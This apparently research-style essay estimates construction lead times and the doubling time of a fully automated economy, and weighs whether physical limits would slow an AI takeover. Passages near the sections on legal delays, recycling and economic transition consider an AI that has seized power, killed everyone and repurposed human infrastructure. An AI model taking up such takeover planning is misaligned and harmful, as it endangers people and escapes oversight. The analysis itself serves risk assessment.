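Drones are much easier to make than humanoids. Their motors usually turn the propellers directly, so they need none of the precision reducers that limit humanoid production. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think makers could reach 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, more than 60 times the number of humanoids they call clearly achievable. The gap is partly due to the drone industry already being much larger.

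An FPV drone also only has to work once. OSW estimates that 60% to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, and the army keeps buying the drones because a failure costs only a few hundred dollars. A robot that failed that often at replacing pumps in a chip plant would do more harm than good. But robots that last for years would accumulate, while Ukraine has to replace most of its drones continually. A robot industry could therefore build up a large workforce with much lower yearly output than the drone industry.

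The pilots also matter, because they supply the sight and judgement that an FPV drone lacks, so the drone can be useful as soon as it leaves the workshop. Epoch AI found that most robots that handle objects without a human operator are still tuned to particular tasks and settings. Buyers will not want millions of them until that changes, however quickly factories could build them.

The drone boom is also smaller when measured in revenue rather than units. Ukraine's drone makers had revenues of up to 100 billion hryvnias in 2024, or about $2.4 billion. That would buy 60,000 humanoids at $40,000 each, only slightly more than the world is on course to ship in 2026. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that many small firms can double output in under a year when the parts already exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make millions of humanoids a year. That would cost tens of billions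 of dollars and require parts that suppliers do not yet make in such numbers.

Ground robots would be a closer comparison than FPV drones. Ukraine's general staff told RBC-Ukraine that the country makes "tens of thousands" a year to do work that would otherwise put soldiers at risk. That figure is too vague to calculate a growth rate from, and most of these machines are remote-controlled vehicles without hands. But they have to withstand mud, cold and rough ground for more than one trip, so records of how long they last and how often people repair them would be better evidence about working robots than any count of FPV drones.

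## How long do mines, chip plants and power plants take, and how much could AI save?

Ukraine's drone workshops could expand quickly because factories elsewhere already made the parts. The copper, chips and electricity that AI runs on come from much larger sites, which take years to plan and build. The table splits their lead times into stages. Lead time usually runs from the decision to build or order something until it works, but for mines it starts when geologists find the deposit.

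| Project | Exploration or design | Permits | Wait for equipment | Construction | Testing and ramp-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine | about 10 years | 2 years, or 7–10 in the US | during construction | 2.4 years | 1–2 years | 16 years to first output |
| Chip plant, Taiwan | 6–13 months | with design | during construction | 13 months | 1–2 years | about 3 years |
| Chip plant, US | 14–20 months | with design | during construction | 24 months | 1–2 years | 4–5 years |
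| Gas plant, large turbine | 1–2 years | with design | 5 years | 2–3 years | a few months | 5–6 years |
| Nuclear plant | standard design | 2–4 years | during construction | 5–14 years | with construction | 7–18 years |
| Solar farm with batteries | under 1 year | over 3 years for the grid | 1–3 years, during permits | about 1 year | weeks to months | over 5 years |
| Large transformer | a few months | none | 1–3 years | a few months | weeks | 1–4 years |

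Some entries are typical industry ranges rather than survey results. These include the times for designing and building gas plants and solar farms, licensing reactors, and ramping up mines.

### Mines

Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, studied 232 deposits for the data company S&P Global. The 203 that are now working mines took 14 years on average from discovery to first production. The other 29 have reached feasibility studies but not production, and will average nearly 30 years if they open when expected. Lead times in an earlier S&P Global sample of 127 mines ranged from six to 32 years, and a later sample that included lithium mines averaged about 16 years.

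*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) divides the average development time for copper mines into 12.4 years of exploration and studies, 1.4 years until the owner starts building, and 2.4 years of construction. The American mining industry's trade association, which wants faster permits, supported the work.

Much of those 12.4 years can be spent waiting. Prospectors found the Lithium Nevada deposit in 1978, and in 2024 Bonakdarpour and colleagues listed the mine as expected to open in 2026, 48 years after the discovery. For most of that time the world needed little lithium. S&P Global similarly links the slowest nickel mines to low prices in the 1980s and 1990s, which made it hard to raise money. A surge in demand could therefore shorten the first stage even without AI.

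Manalo also reports that lead times for the unopened mines are five times as long as those in the 1990s. This comparison exaggerates the trend because his sample starts with deposits found in 1990, so any mine in it that opened during the 1990s must have taken less than ten years.

For the barrier argument, the time from a finished study to production matters more than the time from discovery, because companies already know of many deposits they have not developed. At the average pace for copper mines, a deposit whose studies are complete could start producing in under four years.

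### Chip plants

TSMC (2026) said on an investor call in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach its planned output. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, says design, permits and construction take 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The gap was smaller in the 2010s, when fabs took an average of 642 days in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

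TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to commercial production, or four and a half from its announcement. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020 and began building in spring 2021, and Focus Taiwan dates commercial production to the last quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, which seems too long.

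TSMC plans to build later Arizona fabs in about two years, but more work remains once the building is finished. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and expects volume production only in the second half of 2027. Installing and testing machines takes up most of the time in between.

A new generation of chips takes longer still. TSMC (July 2026) estimated that developing one, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years. AI systems that only needed more chips could avoid most of the development time by copying working fabs.

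### Power plants and transformers

The turbine is now the longest wait in building a gas plant. Large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery, and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to Noble's *5-year waits and rising costs*. Noble manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Power also quotes five years.

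Making the turbine takes very little of that time. The wait is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output. GE Vernova, an American maker, has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is scheduling new orders for delivery in 2031 (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The company has aimed to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from 2026, so the backlog would take nearly six years to clear. Doubling output would halve the wait, even if each turbine took as long to make as before.

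Practice can make reactor construction much faster. The three reactors that joined the grid in 2025 took from 62 months (in China) to 163 months (in India) to build, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association, an industry group, attributes China's speed partly to building standard designs in series. Asianet Newsable's *China's nuclear capacity surged 76% from 2016–2024* puts the average between 2012 and 2021 at six years in China and about nine worldwide. Licensing and site preparation take additional time.

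Solar farms and batteries are quick to build, but in the United States they wait years for a grid connection. For power projects of all kinds, the median time from applying for a connection to signing an agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time from applying to operating was more than five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data reported by the American Public Power Association. The wait for a connection was about 18 months in 2015, according to Techstrong IT.

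Every one of these plants also needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and estimates of the wait for large ones differ:

- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.
- POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites an American survey from mid-2025 with an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years.
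- IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* gives up to four years, twice as long as in 2021.

A broker, Patrick Tarver, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he can deliver within 12 to 14 months of a customer approving the drawings. He blames buyers who consider only suppliers they already know. Tarver earns a commission on sales, but if he is right, the factory work takes about a year at most, and queues and procurement rules account for the rest of the wait. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports that makers are expanding and buyers are turning to countries with spare capacity. Relief will be gradual, because a maker needs three to four years to add a factory, according to Daemers (2026), in *Europe's Power Grid Challenge*.

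### A formula for the total

AI will not hasten every stage equally. If a stage now takes time t, and AI makes it s times as fast, the stage will take t/s. The total is the sum over all stages:

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

For the average copper mine, we assume that permits take two of the 12.4 years before the decision to build, as they might in Canada or Australia. The speed-ups below are illustrations, not forecasts.

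| Stage of a copper mine | Years now | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 10.4 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Permits and consultation | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Decision to build | 1.4 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Construction | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Total | 16.2 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

Speeding up two stages fivefold makes the whole project only 2.7 times as fast. Even if exploration and the decision to build took no time, the mine would take 3.6 years. If permits took eight of the 12.4 years, as they can in the United States, the same speed-ups would give a total of nearly 11 years.

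An estimate of how long a chip plant takes can combine Exyte's shortest times for design and permits with its construction times and an 18-month ramp-up, which is the middle of TSMC's range.

| Stage of a chip plant | Taiwan now | US now | Speed-up | Taiwan with AI | US with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6 months | 14 months | 4 | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Construction | 13 months | 24 months | 1.5 | 8.7 months | 16 months |
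| Ramp-up | 18 months | 18 months | 1.25 | 14.4 months | 14.4 months |
| Total | 37 months | 56 months | | 25 months | 34 months |

If AI made design and permits instant and construction ten times as fast, the Taiwanese fab would take 16 months and the American one 17, and nearly all of that time would be ramp-up. In general, if AI cannot speed up a stage that takes a fraction f of today's total time, the whole project can become at most 1/f times as fast.

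The formula assumes that each stage starts when the one before it ends, but builders often overlap stages. In Exyte's figures, American construction starts in month 14, although permits and design can run until month 20. A gas plant's owner can get permits and prepare the site during the five-year wait for a turbine, so adding up the stages would overstate the total time. In such cases, the longest chain of dependent tasks determines the finish date, and speeding up other tasks saves no time.

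### What AI could hasten, and what resists

AI should help most with stages that consist of thinking and paperwork. It could search geological data for places to drill, compare thousands of plant layouts, and write permit applications. The American government estimates that an environmental impact statement for a mine on federal land takes about four years, according to Bonakdarpour and colleagues. Much of that time goes to studying, drafting and revising, which AI could shorten if officials also used it to review the drafts.

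Hearings and lawsuits are harder to shorten than paperwork. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold mine in October 2025, four months after issuing it, because local people protested. In the Philippines, a provincial ban on open-pit mining held up the Tampakan copper project for 12 years, according to *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025). Better paperwork would not have settled either dispute, because people objected to the mines themselves.

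But these legal delays last only as long as governments enforce the rules. A state at war could suspend the rules, and an AI that had already taken power could ignore them. The delays therefore slow the commercial automation that might lead up to a takeover much more than they would slow industry afterwards.

Physical stages are harder to eliminate. Concrete usually takes about 28 days to reach its design strength. Builders can keep working on it after a few days, use faster mixes or bring in ready-made sections, so curing adds weeks to a project rather than years. Mine shafts are a bigger obstacle. Crews often advance a deep shaft by only two or three metres a day, so reaching ore a kilometre down takes about a year or more. Extra machines do not help much, because few fit at the bottom of a shaft.

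The ramp-up of a fab is hard to shorten for a different reason. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to pass through the whole process, so an 18-month ramp-up has room for about six full trials in sequence. AI could learn more from each trial, test many settings in parallel, or catch faults partway through, but it could not measure how the finished chips perform until the wafer had completed the process.

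Robot crews could work at night, and Taiwan gives a rough idea of how much time that could save. Builders there work on fabs around the clock and finish the construction stage in 13 months, while American builders, who don't work around the clock, take 24. Night work explains only part of this 1.8-fold difference in speed. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, told an industry conference that Taiwanese builders can work from drawings with half the usual detail because they "do it every day", Semiconductor Digest reported. A construction speed-up of 1.5 times would therefore be plausible in Arizona but ambitious in Taiwan, where crews already work at night.

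Robots might save more time by relieving shortages of workers. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of data center takes about five person-years of skilled labor to build, and each megawatt of generation another six. A one-gigawatt data center with its own power plant would therefore need about 11,000 person-years. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, but once one robot could wire a building, others could gain the skill through a software update. At today's speeds, though, a robot takes a 20-hour day to do the work a person does in two to seven hours, so a robot crew would have to be larger than a human crew to keep pace.

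### Three fast builds

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of how quickly a large plant can be built. Some accounts say it took 168 days and others say it took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. The two agree if the 168 are working days, since at five a week they make just under eight months. The whole lead time was about 17 months. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. It also had the advantages of already knowing how to make the car and of building in a city that wanted the plant.

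In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI set up a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It avoided most of the construction by using an empty appliance factory, and it brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The county issued an air permit for some of the turbines only in July 2025, after a year of operation and threats of a lawsuit. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began on bare ground in June 2024, and the first Nvidia racks arrived about a year later. These projects show how fast companies can assemble data centers using chips and turbines from existing factories. Their schedules don't include the time needed to build those factories.

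TSMC's expansion is a better test. The company built or converted nine fab phases (sections of a site with their own production space) a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TrendForce reports that the nine for 2026 include packaging plants, which connect finished chips to one another and to memory.

In September, a TSMC executive made the bolder claim that the company was expanding five times faster than usual, with 25 plants under construction against the five or six it used to add each year, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). But this compares all the plants under construction with those completed in a normal year. If each takes two to three years to build, 25 at once will yield eight to twelve a year, which fits the nine phases and is about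 double the old pace.

TSMC has therefore doubled how much it builds without halving the time each fab takes. In the same year, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, still told investors there were "no shortcuts" to the two to three years needed. But a company can grow fast despite a long lead time if it starts more fabs every year. TSMC plans to raise capacity for its most advanced chips by 70% a year through 2028, which would double it about every 16 months. As long as somebody will pay for many plants at once, a long lead time mainly delays the start of such growth.

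### Measured savings so far

There is little evidence that AI has already shortened such projects. The clearest figure comes from TSMC, which uses AI to compare and adjust the many settings of newly installed machines. The company says this has cut the time needed to validate new machines and reach volume production by more than 20%, Tom's Hardware reports. The table above applies a 20% cut, or a speed-up of 1.25, to the whole 18-month ramp-up. If the cut applies only to validation, and validation takes six of those months, the saving is about five weeks, or 3% of the time needed for a Taiwanese fab.

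Other reported gains have different causes or are still plans. TSMC also moved its newest process from research to its factories 20% faster than the previous one, which it attributes to closer teamwork between researchers and fab staff. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of a fab before construction, but he gave no measured saving. In July 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a project to draft reactor licensing documents with AI, which may save time.

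Grid connection will be one of the first steps where time savings from AI could appear. The American Public Power Association reports that many grid operators are adopting AI and automation for connection studies, and four large ones signed a record volume of connection agreements in 2025. New rules and withdrawn applications also helped, so nobody can yet say how much of the improvement is due to AI.

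These small numbers are weak evidence of what AI could eventually do, because projects finished in 2026 went through most of their design and permitting years ago, with much weaker AI systems. A mine that used today's best models from its first survey would not normally open until the early 2040s, so evidence from finished projects will always lag behind the technology.

### Ways round a long lead time

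The quickest way to get a new fab is often to convert an existing factory. TSMC is converting lines for its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one, which can reuse 85% to 90% of the machines. It is also closing two old fabs to free their space for more advanced work. In 2024 it bought a factory from the screen maker Innolux to turn into a chip-packaging plant. That plant should be able to process more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, so even with the building already in place, reaching large-scale production would take about two years.

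Buyers can also choose equipment with a shorter queue. Noble reports that 70% of the turbines sold in 2025 were smaller than 100 megawatts, and a data center can run on several of those instead of one large turbine. Some developers avoid the grid queue by putting solar panels and batteries on the customer's site, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Solar's Momentum At Mid-2026 Will Help It Overcome Snags* (2026). Aluminium can replace copper in many cables, though the cables have to be thicker.

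Recycling would reduce the need for new mines, but slowly under normal conditions, because most metal is still in use. The IEA estimates that by 2050 recycling could cut the need for new mines by 40% for copper and 25% for lithium, if countries keep their climate pledges.

That limit would no longer apply if humanity died out. Wires, pipes and machines now in use hold several hundred million tonnes of copper, while mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year. A surviving AI population could strip empty cities for metal, take power from plants that used to serve homes, and keep running existing mines and fabs. It would not have to wait 16 years for a new copper mine, though it would need robots to do all this, and scrap metal would not fix a broken chip-making machine. Long lead times limit how fast such a population could grow beyond today's industry, but they are much weaker evidence that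 it could not survive on what people left behind.

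## How fast could an automated economy double?

Long lead times determine how soon the first automated mines, chip plants and power stations could open. After that, growth depends on how much new equipment the machines can make in a year relative to the equipment needed to make it. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar roughly estimate this growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from their research group, Forethought. They use "industrial explosion" to mean very fast growth driven by automated factories that build more automated factories.

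### Ten times the output from people

Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin while people still do the physical work, under instructions from AI. They multiply three gains:

- AI coaching makes the average worker about as productive as the best workers, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average within a firm. They count this as a factor of 2.
- AI planning makes the average firm about as productive as the top firms, a factor of 3.
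- People whose office jobs AI has taken move into manual work, which doubles the number of manual workers.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. The version posted on a forum says this could happen within a few years.

A tenfold gain looks optimistic. The gains overlap, because top firms are productive partly because they have good workers. The calculation also leaves out machines, which limit how much extra workers can add. Doubling the workers on a bottling line, for example, will not double the number of bottles it fills. Damon Binder uses a much smaller gain from better management. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close roughly a third of that gap.

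This gain would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Growth could keep compounding only if the economy could make its own workers.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots could do all physical work, with today's machines but plenty of AI to run them.

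The first method compares the equipment that factories own with the value they add each year. If a factory holds $1 billion of equipment and makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can reproduce itself in a year. For American manufacturing as a whole in 2022, the calculation is:

$5.4 trillion of physical capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought's page inverts this formula, dividing value added by capital, and gives both amounts in billions. Official data show that they must be trillions. The American standards agency NIST puts manufacturing's contribution to GDP in 2022 at $2.3 trillion in 2012 prices, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives an annual rate of $2.95 trillion for the third quarter of 2025. The capital figure is harder to check, but its order of magnitude is right. The Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of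 Fixed Assets* (2025) shows that all American businesses held $33.7 trillion of buildings, equipment and similar assets in 2022, so Forethought's figure would give manufacturing 16% of the total.

The factories would take 2.1 years to produce equipment worth as much as themselves if the new equipment stood idle. If it went straight to work, growth would compound and the stock would double in about 17 months (2.1 years × ln 2). If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, doubling would instead take about 22 months.

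Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half of the costs. That share is about right, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* (2026) shows that manufacturers paid $1.02 trillion in 2022, or 39% of value added, not counting benefits. But robots would probably cost less than people, and the factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less, which depends mostly on their guess that very capable AI would make the equipment two to four times as productive.

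Their second method asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times as many hours, and if AI makes it twice as productive as the average worker, it does $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year, or five months. (The page prints this formula upside down too.)

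Five months is too short because a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. A company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a whole new set of factories, making that charge ten times as large. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These problems become manageable at a doubling time of one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

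This method depends heavily on what the robot can do. At today's speeds, a robot working 20 hours a day does as much work as a person does in two to seven hours. At $20 an hour, that work is worth $15,000 to $51,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would take two to seven years to pay for itself even if it never broke down. The five-month figure is for a robot with a control system that nobody has built yet.

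Davidson and Hadshar trust the first method more, but they write in one place that the first doubling would take about a year and in another that it would take "a few years".

They expect later doublings to be faster, because robots would become cheaper to make. They estimate from learning curves in other industries that the stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each. The stock would then grow 512-fold in just over five years. The doublings could not keep getting faster forever. As a rough limit, they note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

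### Binder's method in a toy economy

Neither of these methods covers the whole production chain. A factory that makes machines needs steel, electricity and buildings, and the industries that supply them need machines of their own. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) accounts for this by using input-output tables, the official accounts of trade between industries, to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself.

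A toy economy that produces only machines and electricity shows how the calculation works:

- Each machine in the factory makes one new machine a year, which takes a quarter of a unit of electricity.
- Generating one unit of electricity a year takes four machines in a power plant.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines, the factory makes 100 new ones a year and uses 25 units of electricity. Generating that electricity takes another 100 machines, so the economy needs 200 machines to make 100 a year. Of the new machines, 20 replace worn-out ones. The other 80 increase the total by 80 ÷ 200, or 40% a year.

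No other division of the 200 machines gives faster growth. With 120 in the factory and 80 in the power plant, there is only enough electricity to make 80 machines, and growth falls to 30%. With 80 in the factory and 120 in the power plant, the factory can also make only 80, and some electricity goes to waste. The 40% is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy can reach if it reinvests all its output in making more of itself. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

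For a real economy, the condition for steady growth at rate g is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. The matrix A records what each industry uses up to make its product, D records what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B records the equipment it must hold. Binder solves for the value of g at which every industry makes exactly what all the others need. Only one value meets this condition, and only one mix of industries can grow at that rate.

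In today's economy, the need for human workers breaks this loop. If every machine in the toy economy needs an operator, 80 more machines need 80 more operators, and factories can't make people. Robots close the loop because factories can make them like any other machine. Suppose the robots needed to run the 200 machines cost as much as 10 machines. The economy then needs the equivalent of 210 machines to make 100 a year, 21 of which are replacements, and it grows by 38% a year instead of 40%. Even if the robots cost ten times as much, it still grows by 23% a year.

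### The central estimate and what slows it

Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work, that plants run around the clock with pauses for maintenance, and that production methods otherwise stay the same. In his calculation, a robot body costs $30,000, and a server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers. He gets a continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year, which treats new equipment as contributing immediately. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 ÷ 0.788 years, or about ten and a half months. If plants kept today's working hours, the doubling time would be 15 months.

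The table shows how Binder's results change when he varies one assumption at a time. The last row comes from his later summary of the work, and its growth rate follows from the doubling time he gives there.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Average delay of six months for buildings, five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 13 months |
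| Average delay of two years for buildings, six months for equipment | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Mining, oil and gas need five times as much equipment | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All energy from solar farms with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| All energy from nuclear plants | 0.50 | 17 months |
| People consume half of the output | about 0.42 | 20 months |

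The delays in the table are shorter than construction times because builders use materials gradually, so the materials wait on average about half the construction period before they are useful. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to about a year of building. The two-year delay is close to that of a Taiwanese chip plant today. Such a plant takes 13 months to build, and half of that plus 18 months of ramp-up comes to about two years. If every building in the economy were as slow as a chip plant, output would still double every year and a half.

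Binder's delays exclude two of the longest waits builders now face. He treats a five-year queue for a gas turbine as a shortage of turbine factories, which a growing economy would fix by building more. That is reasonable for modeling steady growth but of little use for the first few years. When he later looked at delays industry by industry, he also assumed that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits, which is a political rather than an engineering assumption.

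Several of these problems would occur together. With twice as much equipment for mining and energy, a six-month delay for buildings and a one-month delay for equipment, Binder gets a doubling time of 14 months. If people also consume almost half of the output, it rises to about 26 months. "Every one to two years" is therefore a fairer summary of his results than "every year".

### Running out of materials

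The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that producing 30 times as much as today would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Growing 30-fold takes about five doublings, so on Binder's figures an automated economy might face this shortage within five to ten years.

Metals hardly affect Binder's growth rate, because mining them uses so little of the economy's equipment. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Copper could still run short in an economy ten times the size of today's, though aluminium can replace it in most wiring. Oil is a much tighter limit. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the remaining oil, so the economy would have to switch to other energy after about two doublings.

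The Foundation's argument is a good reason to doubt that output could grow a thousandfold with present methods, but a weak reason to doubt the first two or three doublings. Those might be enough for an AI that wanted to do without people.

### Getting there from today's economy

In the toy economy, growth of 40% a year required half the machines to be in the factory. With only 10 of its 200 machines there, it would make 10 machines a year, too few to replace the ones that wear out. The American economy has a similar problem, because it produces many consumer goods and services but little of the equipment that makes other equipment.

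| Industry | Share of output now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal parts | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how the economy could change from one mix to the other, using 71 broader industries. Binder uses a computer program to find the investments over time that would reach the fast-growing mix soonest without letting anyone's consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, take much longer because the sector is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. The table shows how many years utilities would take to grow if new plants could start running as soon as they were paid for.

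| Utilities output | Today's working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With realistic construction delays, electricity takes about four years to double even if everyone works around the clock, and another two to double again, according to Binder. The annual doublings begin only after that.

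The number of robots rises faster. With plants running around the clock, the model economy passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year, roughly the number AI might need to operate without human workers. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate that makers could plausibly be producing 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. However, in the model, money goes wherever it will bring the fastest growth, with perfect foresight and no competing companies, so a real economy would probably be slower.

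Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials saves a few months at most. Most equipment makes things that people consume, and much of the other capital is housing. An AI that had killed everyone would not need to maintain consumption, so it could convert food factories and shopping centres to other uses. Binder did not model that case. It would probably shorten the transition somewhat, but the AI would have to do the work with the robots that already existed when it killed everyone.

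### Energy as the tightest sector

Binder later compared industries by payback time, meaning how long an industry's equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. No economy can grow faster than its slowest essential industry allows. With today's energy mix, the slowest is oil and gas extraction, at about 40 days. Machine tools take 29 days, steel 18 days and computing about 10 days.

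In an economy that runs on solar power, electricity generation takes about 570 days to pay for itself, 20 times as long as machine tools. That alone limits growth to a doubling every 13 months, and the economy as a whole would double about every 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow much faster growth. Burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate, but an AI that did not care about the climate could do it anyway.

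A solar farm takes a long time to generate the energy used to make it, partly because it is built to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder sketches a solar grid with thin panels and little spare material that could do this in about ten days. With the factories included, the grid could double in two to three weeks. Binder developed the design with the help of an AI model, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes in bulk. The design is better evidence that physics allows very fast growth than that anyone could build such a grid soon.

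Binder also looked for savings that need no new technology. An economy without human workers could leave out offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. It could also return to some older methods, which would become the better choice if robots made labour cheap. Over the past 70 years, American industry has replaced workers with ever more expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but ties up more equipment per tonne of steel. As a result, the economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Counting such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Many of the inputs are guesses, including AI-generated estimates of how cheaply engineers could build each kind of equipment.

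### Slow robots and scarce chips

All these figures assume that AI can do every job in the industries that matter. In August 2026, Binder wrote that current systems fell well short of this and that he had failed to automate his own job. He expects an AI that can do all remote work to be able to run robots too, since remote jobs such as mechanical engineering already require a good understanding of the physical world.

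Capable but slow robots would not change the result much. A $30,000 robot working at a tenth of human speed costs as much per task as a $300,000 robot working at human speed, so the row for tenfold costs in the table above roughly covers this case, with a doubling time of 18 months. It does not cover robots that cannot do a job at all, because adding more of them would not get the job done.

Chips could be a hidden bottleneck. A reader of the series suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part. Binder replied that chip plants are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by starting more plants. But he accepted that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry, and said he had not investigated this in detail. The tables measure purchases in dollars, but a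 machine that only one company can make could account for very little of that spending and still delay production across the economy. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

How much this matters depends on how much computing each robot needs. Binder uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, replacing one worker would take about eight servers, costing more than $3 million. Binder agrees that this would hold back growth but expects the cost to fall quickly. TSMC plans to expand its most advanced capacity by 70% a year, which is already close to the pace his model requires, though this expansion starts from a small base and depends on thousands of skilled people.

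### Jobs that only people can do

Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20 because robots can't, everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects that somebody would have automated the last task by then.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that workers can move to where the jobs are and learn to do them. An unemployed accountant in Ohio could do little for a mine in Chile, though instructions from an AI would help. The calculation also concerns growth rather than independence from human labor. In Binder's example, the economy becomes 20 times as large while the whole workforce does the one thing machines cannot do, and the economy would stop if those people stopped working. Industry could therefore double every year while AI remained as dependent on people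 as it is now.

### Delay, regulation and demand

Companies might take years to adopt the robots. Binder calls such a lag a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive, which could be 2030 or 2050. He is probably right about long-run growth. In his simple calculation, the economy's output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector every year, about what the United States now invests in physical capital. If they put in only 0.1%, output still doubles in about 12 years, because most of the automated sector's growth comes from the sector itself. But those seven extra years matter to the physical barrier argument, because they could be most of the time during which people are protected.

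Governments could also ban the robots. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Yet a small country that went ahead alone would need machine tools, magnets and chips from abroad, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. His tables are for an economy that already contains every industry it needs. Few countries are close to that, though China is probably the closest.

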